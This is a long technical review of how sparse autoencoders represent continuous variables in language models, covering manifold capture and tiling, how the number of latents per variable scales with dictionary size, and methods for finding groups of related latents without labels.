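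Two further benchmarks confirm that ordinary SAEs rarely achieve compact capture, even under more favourable conditions. In one, Fel and colleagues used 128 manifolds in 128 dimensions, half straight segments and half curved, with four present at a time. They gave the TopK SAE as many latents for each manifold as its embedding dimension, and reported the best configuration from a range of settings. On average, it explained only about 53% of the variance, while a calculation from the true subspaces explained 99%. This SAE could use negative strengths, so restriction to a cone cannot explain the shortfall. The average includes the straight segments, which need only one signed latent each, so the SAE either failed on many of those too or captured almost nothing of the curves in so few latents.

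Jerpelea and Ananthram trained an SAE on a similar collection. Its raw latents reached an R² of 0.36. Grouping the latents by their firing patterns raised it to between 0.60 and 0.65, which means much of the missing information was spread over several latents.

### Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five architectures:

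- the standard ReLU SAE with a penalty on total strength
- JumpReLU
- TopK
- BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a batch of tokens as a whole
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The sparsity of the standard SAEs depends on the penalty weight, while the others had sparsity budgets of 64, 128 or 256. The main analysis keeps only the 16 of the 25 listed SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance in held-out activations.

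The researchers collected activations for nine variables, mostly by filling in a fixed sentence. For temperature, they used 150 versions of "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" and recorded the activation at the last token. The other variables were age, year, time of the week, colour, geographical location, formality, sentence length and political bias.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the greedy procedure from the benchmark. Explained variance rose as they added latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension of the manifolds. A few latents were not enough to capture a manifold, but the latents that fired were not confined to separate regions of it. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Plots of single latents are consistent with this, since many respond to a limited range of a variable such as the year, and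 their ranges overlap.

They also reconstructed each manifold with a growing number of latents to show how the pieces fit together. With one latent, all reconstructed points lie on a straight line, which approximates only the part of the manifold where that latent fires. Each further latent adds a direction and improves the reconstruction in another region, until the pieces together follow the whole curve.

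Bhalla and colleagues call this a piecewise-linear approximation. As long as the same latents are active, the encoder and decoder are linear apart from fixed offsets, so the reconstruction is a linear function of the activation. That function changes only where a latent switches on or off. Pieces of the reconstructed curve can still bend, because two latents that are active over an arc can reproduce its bend within their plane. Pieces are straight where only one latent varies.

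### How firm the finding of dilution is

The result holds across several architectures, but the curve of explained variance is an average over manifolds and SAEs, so it cannot show whether a particular SAE captured a particular variable compactly. This is plausible because the nine variables differ greatly in shape. Bhalla and colleagues describe temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, the days as a circle, the years as a helix and the locations as a branching tree. A line might need only one or two latents even in an SAE that uses dozens to represent the helix.

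The range of budgets is another limit. In the benchmark, the regime depended on how many latents the SAE could use for the manifolds present, and the researchers knew there were four. Nobody knows how many are present in a Llama activation, so it is unclear whether k = 64 is tight or generous. No SAE with a fixed budget used a smaller k. A smaller budget might produce capture or shattering, but it would also worsen reconstruction, and several SAEs with a budget of 64 already missed the 85% threshold.

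The greedy procedure can also overstate the number of latents needed, for three reasons. The first is that the best latent at each step may not belong to the best group. Suppose two latents span a flat curve exactly, but a third points almost along the curve's longest axis and slightly out of its plane. The procedure may pick the third latent first because it explains the most variance on its own, and then still have to add the other two.

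Second, the procedure chooses latents by their decoder directions and only afterwards checks how strongly they fire. A latent that has a suitable direction but never fires on the manifold therefore takes up a place in the group and contributes nothing.

The third problem concerns opposite latents. Once the procedure has chosen a direction v and subtracted everything along it, the latent for −v appears to explain nothing more. On a centred circle with four latents at right angles, the procedure would choose one latent per axis and reach an R² of 0.5. The other two would then appear to add nothing, although including them would raise R² to 1. This affects the synthetic benchmark, where every manifold is centred and strengths are non-negative. It may matter less in Llama, where latents for the rest of the sentence can shift the curve to one side.

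The number of latents at which the Llama curve levels off is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient group. A search would give a tighter bound if it chose latents by how much their actual contributions improve the reconstruction and could drop earlier choices. It might select considerably fewer latents and still not produce compact capture, because latents that fire on only part of a variable cannot reconstruct the rest of it, however they are chosen.

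## How many latents one variable takes as dictionaries grow

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Some of their additional latents respond to things a smaller dictionary missed, while others may only divide a curve into finer tiles. If most of them only add finer tiles, training a larger SAE reveals few new variables, and one common variable could take up most of the dictionary.

### Sharing latents between features

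Michaud and colleagues modeled how an SAE divides a fixed number of latents among the features in its data. They adapted their model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data of very different sizes.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. They accept that real SAEs violate these assumptions. The benefit is that the losses for separate features simply add up:

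average loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the share of activations in which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and N is the dictionary size. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on feature i when it is present. Training the SAE then amounts to choosing each nᵢ.

If every feature is either on or off, the first latent lowers a feature's loss from 1 to λ, and a second lowers it no further. The best SAE with N latents therefore gives one to each of the N most common features, and a dictionary twice as large finds twice as many features.

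A curved feature can go on absorbing latents. Suppose that its loss falls as n^(−β), and that the frequencies of the features, ranked from most to least common, fall as i^(−(1+α)). One more latent for feature i then saves about

pᵢ β nᵢ^(−(1+β))

At the optimum this saving is the same for every feature, because otherwise the SAE could lower its loss by moving a latent from one feature to another. It follows that

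nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7. The table gives the number of features found, calculated from the formula for nᵢ, with β = 1 for comparison.

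| | 1 million latents | 100 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 0.05 | about 7,500 | about 190,000 |
| α = 0.5, β = 1 | about 260,000 | about 25 million |

In the first row, increasing the number of latents 100 times increases the number of features found only 25 times. The most common feature takes up about a third of the dictionary, and the ten most common together take up over 70%.

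### A single variable can absorb a dictionary

In this example, every feature is a manifold with the same loss curve. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a milder case, again with α = 0.5, in which only the most common feature was a manifold with a power-law loss and all others were on or off. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

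This number follows from the rule of equal savings, because with β = 0.05 the 97-millionth latent on the manifold still saves about as much as the first latent on the three-millionth discrete feature.

But the result depends on the power law holding up to nearly 100 million latents. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the power law must eventually fail, because the penalty keeps the loss above a minimum. On the hue circle, the loss also approaches that minimum much faster, at a rate corresponding to β = 2. If that circle were the most common feature in the simulation, the same rule would give it only about 9,000 of the 100 million latents.

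The risk therefore comes mainly from features whose values spread over many dimensions. Brill's model has the same property, because its counterpart to β is c/D, where D is the intrinsic dimension of a cluster and c is a constant that depends on the type of network.

### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues do not settle this, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. To estimate α, they ranked latents by firing frequency in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, an openly available set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Frequency fell with rank, with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matches one feature. However, frequencies in their model fall with the exponent 1 + α, so a slope of −0.74 would make α about −0.26. Their model does not cover negative values of α, but this value is on the harmless side of the threshold.

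The slopes are weak evidence because tiling replaces one common feature with many rarer latents, which changes the frequencies that the estimate relies on. Michaud and colleagues also offer a more speculative estimate of α, between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how fast the error of language models falls as the models grow.

Michaud and colleagues estimate β only from synthetic shapes. Their higher-dimensional hyperspheres give a β of 0.05, which is below every positive estimate of α, but this value applies only when all points have the same strength. Whether real SAEs are at risk may therefore depend more on how features vary in strength than on the exact value of α. Michaud and colleagues think the early plateau they found with varying strength is probably the strongest argument against the problem.

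Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in trained SAEs. If thousands of latents crowd onto a low-dimensional manifold, each decoder direction should have a neighbour pointing almost the same way, with a cosine similarity close to 1. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, all of these neighbours were dead, never firing in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold during training and then lost one latent of each pair.

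An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel directions. These may be tiles, or they may be duplicates. A penalty on total activation strength does little to prevent duplicates.

The test is best at detecting tiles on curves. Even with only 24 evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. The test is much less sensitive in the high-dimensional cases that cause the most concern. Among 10,000 directions scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine of only about 0.94 with its nearest neighbour. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence against very fine tiling of curves, but weaker evidence against tiling in many dimensions.

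### Line position in dictionaries of different sizes

A more direct test is to follow one variable through several dictionaries. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that can learn from a text's earlier lines where to break the next one. It represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten latents tile this curve. (The dictionary is a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.)

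Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found latents with very similar receptive fields in each, which widened in the same way towards the end of the line. They call this set of tiles "in some sense canonical" and conclude that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues feared, in which larger dictionaries keep using more latents for one variable, does not occur here.

Ten is also far fewer latents than minimising the loss alone would produce. If line position behaved like the hue circle and were the most common feature, the rule of equal savings with α = 0.5 would give it nearly 3,000 latents out of 10 million. If it were a thousand times rarer, it would still get almost 300. Something other than dictionary size must be limiting the number of tiles. One candidate is noise in the model's character count. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count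 from the activations, with a root-mean-square error of about five characters, so much narrower tiles might add little to the reconstruction. A one-layer encoder's difficulty with features of varying strength could also limit the number.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tiles agree because a line starts at zero, which may anchor the first tile and, through it, the ones that follow. A full circle has nothing to fix the positions of its tiles. They did not test this hypothesis. It could explain why the tiles are in the same places, but not why a larger dictionary doesn't divide them further.

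The dictionaries may instead copy divisions in the network itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. It found eight latents in Gemma 3 4B with clean peaks at particular line positions, and seven of them followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. If Claude has similar neurons, dictionaries of any size could learn the same tiles without an anchor at the start of the line.

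The tiles in Claude did split in one respect. Three latents fire about 20 to 45 characters into a line, but one does so for lines of any width, another prefers wide lines, and the third prefers positions near the end of the permitted width. They combine position with a second variable rather than dividing position more finely.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) explains why larger dictionaries might favour such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one has to fire. This lowers the sparsity penalty even though the larger dictionary contains no new information. A variable can therefore take more latents as it occurs with more variables, even if its own tiles stay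 the same width.

### Weekdays in GPT-2

The days of the week show splitting more clearly. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smallest has a single weekday latent, which fires strongly on all seven days. The SAE with 49,152 latents has a separate latent for each day, and the average of their seven directions is close to the direction of the smallest SAE's weekday latent. The largest SAE has ten weekday latents, one for each day and three that fire on every day.

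The dictionary grew 128-fold, while the weekday group grew tenfold. We can't tell from this whether tiling has a natural limit, because there are only seven weekdays to separate. There are many more years, and the year latents had not finished splitting. Only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years, and most year latents still covered ranges or other patterns, such as the beginnings and ends of decades.

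The weekday latents are a tiny part of these dictionaries. To see where most of the additional capacity goes, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding a latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one usually improved the reconstruction if the latent's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every existing direction. Adding a latent with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match.

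At this scale, doubling the dictionary seems to add mostly new information, but some of the 657 could be tiles. A new direction midway between three perpendicular ones has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the test would count it as new even though it lies in a subspace the smaller SAE already covers.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect larger dictionaries to keep what smaller ones found. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed list of M directions, or atoms, using at most K of them at a time with non-negative strengths. The atoms must also be distinct enough that nobody could confuse one sparse combination with another. Formally, for some fixed γ above zero (unrelated to the exponent above), every list of strengths v with at most 2K nonzero entries must satisfy

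‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where the columns of A are the atoms.

The recovery principle concerns a dictionary of size m that is too small to hold all M atoms. It must use the same K, satisfy the same condition as the atoms and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Provided that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, such a dictionary contains a close match for every atom whose frequency satisfies

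pᵢ ≥ C · (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + p_M)

Here the atoms are ranked by frequency and C is a constant. A dictionary recovers an atom if the atom is common enough compared with all the atoms that do not fit. As m grows, the right-hand side shrinks and more atoms meet the condition.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary. Even for someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement, separate words for the two are more useful than one word for the pair. With only the combined word, describing a tree on its own would take a second word to cancel the pavement.

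If frequencies fall as in the allocation model with α = 0.5, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only roughly as the cube root of m. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations.

They tested the principle on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted the directions in a smaller SAE that had a match in every larger one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column of the table shows how many directions matched between two SAEs of the same size trained from different random starting points.

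| Latents | Gemini, matched in all larger SAEs | Nemotron, matched in all larger SAEs | Gemini, matched in second SAE of same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions at 4,096 latents therefore persist up to 131,072. The share is lower for directions at 32,768 latents, but even two SAEs of that size have only about half of their directions in common. More common latents were more likely to persist in the larger dictionaries, as the principle predicts.

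Peng and colleagues also predict that a broad latent that splits should eventually return alongside its narrower versions. In their example, with 512 latents, one Gemini latent covered nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the closest latent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. With 131,072, there was again a latent for the whole group, alongside the narrower ones. The dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs had a larger sparsity budget, so a tight budget may cause much of the splitting. The three all-day latents in the largest GPT-2 SAE fit the predicted return of broad latents.

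A larger dictionary does not always find many more stable units. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. When they increased the size of each transcoder from 32,000 to a million latents, the number of latents that matched across a pair rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. This resembles the slow discovery in the allocation model, but it may not come from tiling, because many of the unmatched latents had stayed close to their random starting directions.

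### Whether the principle covers continuous variables

The recovery principle does not cover a curve with more tiles than dimensions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with strengths that are not all zero, sums to zero. If K is at least two, this violates the condition on ‖Av‖. The same problem arises for the eight hue latents on their circle, and it would arise for Claude's ten line-position latents if they lay exactly in the six-dimensional subspace that contains most of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem on compact capture similarly excludes tiled dictionaries.

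The measured persistence does not rule out finer tiling either. If at least four latents are evenly spaced around a circle, every point on it is within 45° of a decoder direction, so the cosine between them is at least 0.707. A tile from a small dictionary would therefore usually have a match in a larger one, even if the larger one divided the circle into hundreds of pieces.

Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how their activations correlate across texts, which is a stricter test for tiles. If a rare on–off latent covers a third of another's range, the two correlate at only about 0.58, below the threshold of 0.7. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents in dictionaries of 4,096 persisted in every larger SAE. These percentages cover whole dictionaries, and Peng and colleagues do not report separate figures for latents that tile a continuous variable.

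They argue that curves are compatible with atoms, since a few one-dimensional features that fire in overlapping patterns can produce a curve by themselves. Their examples are groups of month and colour latents in the largest Gemini SAE. For the 366 days of the year, they picked twelve month-related latents by inspection, so twelve is not a full count of the calendar latents.

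## Finding the groups without labels

Nobody has a list of the variables a network represents along curves, so someone searching a dictionary of 65,536 latents has to work out from the SAE itself which of them belong together. They can group latents either by the directions they point in or by the inputs they fire on. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction and found circles for weekdays and months. Bhalla and colleagues argue that directions can be misleading and that firing patterns are a better guide.

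### Clustering decoder directions

If an SAE covers a plane with many latents, neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so a clustering algorithm should put them together. The procedure of Engels and colleagues has five steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Divide the latents into clusters. One way is to link every pair whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treat each connected group as a cluster. Another is spectral clustering, which makes a preset number of groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups.
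3. For one cluster at a time, run a large sample of activations through the SAE and set all latents outside the cluster to zero. Skip any activation on which none of the cluster's latents fire.
4. Decode what remains. The result is a cloud of points that contains only this cluster's contribution.
5. Calculate the cloud's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, and look for a curve in the planes they span. Statistical tests can replace or support the inspection.

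Linking can put dissimilar latents in the same cluster if a chain of similar latents connects them. On the hue circle with eight latents, opposite latents have a cosine of −1, but neighbours 45° apart link them. The chain breaks if neighbouring latents are too far apart. A cosine threshold of 0.5 removes every link wider than 60°, so five or fewer evenly spaced latents would each form their own cluster.

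Engels and colleagues first tried the procedure on synthetic points from two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents and used spectral clustering to split the latents into two groups. The groups matched the two planes exactly, and decoding each group reproduced its circle almost perfectly. Language models are harder because the number of groups is unknown and many features are present at once.

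### Two measures of irreducibility

Real activations rarely fit the definition of an irreducible feature exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature is to splitting into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

The separability index S concerns independent parts. For a feature in a plane,

S = min I(a; b), over all rotations of the axes

Here a and b are the two coordinates after the rotation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one coordinate by knowing the other. If S is near zero, some rotation makes the coordinates almost independent.

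For example, suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon. At most rotations, every day has a different horizontal coordinate, which identifies the day and therefore its vertical coordinate. The mutual information is then log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. When an axis of symmetry is horizontal, three pairs of days share a horizontal coordinate, and the mutual information falls to 1.95 bits. No rotation gives a lower value, so S is 1.95.

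If four equally common seasons lie at the corners of a square, S is zero. With the axes parallel to the sides, each coordinate takes two values, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. This ring counts as reducible because its points have the same arrangement as two independent yes-or-no features.

The ε-mixture index M concerns parts that never occur together:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]), over all directions v and offsets c

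Here f is a point of the feature. The inequality describes a thin strip, and M is the largest share of the points that one strip can contain. The width of the strip is proportional to both ε and the typical distance of the points from the strip's centre line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

Suppose two dog breeds have perpendicular axes, are equally common, never appear together, and each vary in strength. A strip along one axis contains every point for that breed, so M is at least 0.5. If points are spread evenly around a circle, the best strip lies just inside the rim and contains only about 22% of them. For the seven days of the week, the best strip contains two days, or 29%.

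For the weekday cluster in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues measured an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. The cluster is less clearly irreducible than the ideal heptagon, probably because real activations vary in strength and some points come from tokens other than weekday names. It still scored more irreducible than typical clusters on both measures.

### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 spectral clusters and looked at roughly 500 of them. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a clear circle, in order. The circles for days and months appeared in the second and third principal components, and the circle for years in the third and fourth. The first component mostly represented intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues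 think the whole shape is best described as a cone.

Engels and colleagues then scored all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), using averages over up to four planes per cluster. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so inspecting the top 30 clusters would have turned up all three circles. However, they had already picked out the circles by eye, so the ranks show only that the measures agree with visual judgement, not that they can replace it. The ranks also depend on how the two measures are combined. When they sorted the clusters on each measure separately and used the better of the two positions, the months fell to 105th.

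Spectral clustering was difficult for Mistral 7B because the SAE for its layer 8 had 65,536 latents. Engels and colleagues instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. They inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found circles for the days of the week and the months, but no other obviously irreducible features. The month circle also contained seasons, with "winter" between December and January.

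The weekday cluster depended on the threshold but not much on the number of neighbours. A threshold that was too low merged all latents into one cluster, and one that was too high left each latent in its own cluster.

Engels and colleagues list several possible reasons for finding so few circles. They may have failed to recognize some features, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may simply not be many. The last explanation looks less likely since Bhalla and colleagues used labelled prompts to find ordered structure for nine variables in Llama-3.1-8B. Several of these, such as temperature and age, lie along lines, which a search for circles would pass over. (Whether a network uses such a structure in its computations is a separate question, which Engels and colleagues tested for the weekday circle by intervening on it.)

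### Where decoder directions mislead

Bhalla and colleagues object that latents for the same manifold can point in different directions. Under compact capture, the latents that span a manifold can be almost perpendicular. Two latents that tile adjacent stretches without overlapping can also have quite different directions.

The severity of this problem depends on how finely the latents tile the curve. Four latents at right angles around a circle have no positive cosines, so any clustering by direction will miss them. With eight or more latents, a cosine threshold of 0.5 links neighbours into a chain, even though latents on distant parts of the curve point in unrelated or opposite directions. The procedure therefore works best for fine tiling and worst for compact capture.

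Latents can also point in similar directions without belonging to a curve. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a small SAE as a "molecule" that mixes several of the network's basic directions. In their Gemini SAE, for example, the separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" words each included some of the direction for words beginning with "a". This shared component makes the latents more similar, although the three prefixes have no meaningful positions along a continuous variable. Peng and colleagues expect such clusters to disappear in large enough dictionaries, but they only sketch this part of their theory.

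The directions of latents carry information about when they fire, at least on a coarse scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 latents from Gemma 2 2B in two ways, first by how often they fired in the same blocks of 256 tokens and then by cosine similarity alone. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. But the groups were very large. When the latents were split into two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. Agreement at this scale doesn't show that the two methods would also agree on which ten latents tile a single variable.

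### An Ising model of firing patterns

To use firing patterns, Bhalla and colleagues first discard the strengths. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i fires on a token and to −1 if it does not. They then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many small parts that can each point up or down. It assigns each pattern of firing the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

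where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j affect each other's chances of firing when the state of every other latent is held fixed. If latent j switches on, the odds that latent i fires are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds about sevenfold, a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor, and a coupling of zero leaves them unchanged.

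Holding the other latents fixed separates direct from indirect relationships. For example, two latents may often fire together only because both respond to words that are common in recipes. If the dictionary also has a latent for recipes, their couplings to that latent can account for this pattern, and the coupling between the two can be near zero.

Latents for the same variable can have positive couplings, as in compact capture, or negative couplings, if they cover separate stretches of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the absolute value of the coupling, which is the main advantage over methods that only look for latents firing together.

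Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by predicting each latent's state from the states of all the others, which avoids summing over every possible pattern. A statistical criterion sets how strongly to penalize couplings, so that the model does not fit noise. The Louvain community-detection algorithm then divides the latents into groups with strong couplings inside them. Finally, the researchers keep a group only if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its latents' activations, as they would for a low-dimensional curve.

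Three difficulties follow from this design:

- A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and each needs a coupling.
- Exclusion is hard to observe in rare latents. If two independent latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they fire together only about once in 100 million tokens. Finding no coincidences in a smaller sample says little about whether they exclude each other.
- The final check can reject a real circle. Suppose each weekday activates a single latent of its own with equal strength. The variation in the seven activations is then spread evenly over six dimensions, even if the decoder directions place the days on a ring.

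The theory behind the couplings also assumes that every pattern of firing has a nonzero probability. A TopK SAE breaks this assumption, because patterns with more than k active latents never occur. BatchTopK, which Bhalla and colleagues chose for Llama, limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so a single token can have more than k.

### Comparing five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures:

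- the cosine similarity of decoder directions
- the conditional probability that one latent fires given that the other does
- the correlation between activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would if they were independent

Several similarity measures were compared on the top three latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, identified using labelled data. Each measure was calculated for every pair of these latents. A good measure should give high values within each variable and low values between variables. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the variables most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation did not.

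Correlation barely distinguishes rare latents that never fire together from unrelated ones. If two on–off latents each fire on one token in 1,000 and never on the same token, their correlation is about −0.001, while unrelated latents have an expected correlation of zero.

The result for cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it may appear. Nine latents give only 36 pairs, nine of them within a variable, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the separation from a plot. Three latents per variable also leave out most of the neighbours that would form a chain along the curve. The selection may have made this worse, because if Bhalla and colleagues chose the top latents with the greedy procedure they use elsewhere, each choice favoured a direction that the earlier ones did not cover, and so a latent with low cosine similarity to them.

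The comparison also doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, since conditional probability did about as well. Conditional probability can only be high for latents that fire together, so these latents probably overlapped. The Ising model should have a clearer advantage when latents exclude each other, but nine latents from three variables are too few to test this.

### Groups recovered from Llama-3.1-8B

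Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full Ising procedure on a BatchTopK SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and a sparsity budget of 64. The procedure recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the variables they had already studied with labelled data. These groups are useful checks because the procedure did not use the labels.

The method also found a group that nobody had been looking for. Its latents respond to uncertainty in scientific writing and vary with the degree of measurement error and imprecision. To find this group with labelled prompts, someone would have had to think of the variable first. Bhalla and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and they do not report testing whether Llama uses this variable when it predicts text.

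Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the method and call it a workaround. The couplings should form clear groups under compact capture or shattering, but blurred ones under dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix. Bhalla and colleagues place current SAEs in the dilution regime, so the method's signal is weakest for them.

Running control clusters through the same tests helps guard against accidental groups. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this when searching Gemma 2 9B for simplices, shapes such as triangles whose corners represent distinct states and whose interiors represent mixtures of them. Five of 13 priority clusters passed a test of whether position within the simplex helped with prediction, and no control cluster did. Only one cluster also had support from a steering experiment. The search was for a different kind of shape, but it suggests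 that many promising clusters will fail when tested.

### Co-occurrence clusters

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, then divided by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two fired. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 if two latents always fire together and 0 if they never do. They then removed weak links between latents until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

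For the eight hue latents with 90° arcs, neighbours have a Jaccard similarity of one third, so linking neighbours forms a chain around the whole circle. If the arcs did not overlap, every similarity between different latents would be zero, and the group could not be found from these similarities.

The weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues found in layer 0 of GPT-2 shows how such a group can survive. Seven of its eight latents are each specific to one day, and the eighth is a hub linked to the others. The hub fires on weekday tokens with no leading space. Viewed alone, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday, and its role becomes clear only in combination with the other latents. The principal components again show the days in order around a ring, and the hub's activity places tokens without a leading space on a separate ring.

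The months form a similar cluster, but without May, whose latent has no strong links to any other. In Gemma 2 2B, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect number words and compared its direction with those of the SAE's latents. The latent for "one" was the closest match, even though it rarely fired with the others. Comparing directions thus found a member that co-occurrence had missed. Engels and colleagues had suggested combining the two kinds of evidence, for example by giving each pair of latents the larger of its cosine and Jaccard similarities.

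Clarke and colleagues also asked whether such clusters are local codes, in which each value has its own latent, or compositional codes, in which several latents each contribute part of the meaning and together specify the value. Sparsity pushes an SAE towards a local code, but the network itself might use a compositional one because it is more flexible.

Their best example of composition is a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A hub latent fires in all these phrases, while one latent responds mainly to "some of" and another to "all of". For intermediate phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", the balance between these two latents shifts with the amount. Two neighbouring tiles on the hue circle work the same way. Each has its own centre, and their balance gives the hues in between. The distinction between local and compositional codes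 is therefore less sharp for a continuous variable than for separate items.

The SAE's settings also affect how distinct the latents in a cluster are. The SAE with this cluster had about 80 latents active per token. In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22 active, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster whose latents formed more distinct categories. They acknowledge that composition in a small SAE may not reflect composition in the network, since a larger SAE could have a separate latent for each combination.

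Clusters became smaller and less common as dictionaries grew, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that latents become more independent. For tiled variables, this could also happen because narrower tiles overlap less and eventually drop out of a co-occurrence graph, although they still cover the same curve. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure that also counts mutual exclusion.

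### Starting from a known variable

This clustering is unnecessary if the variable is known. A researcher can collect inputs with known values of the variable, divide the values into bins and average each latent's activation within each bin. These averages form the latent's tuning curve. Latents whose curves rise clearly in some bins and stay low in others are candidates for the group. Clarke and colleagues applied this method to a cluster of five latents that fire inside web addresses. They averaged each latent's activation by the character's position in the address and found that most of the latents were active in different sections.

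Measuring tuning curves with labels is usually preferable when the variable is easy to label and the aim is to find every latent that responds to it. Each latent gets its own tuning curve, so a latent for May or "one" is found even if it has no links to the others. This method also needs far less computation. With 50 bins, a dictionary of 32,768 latents requires about 1.6 million averages, compared with 537 million pairwise couplings.

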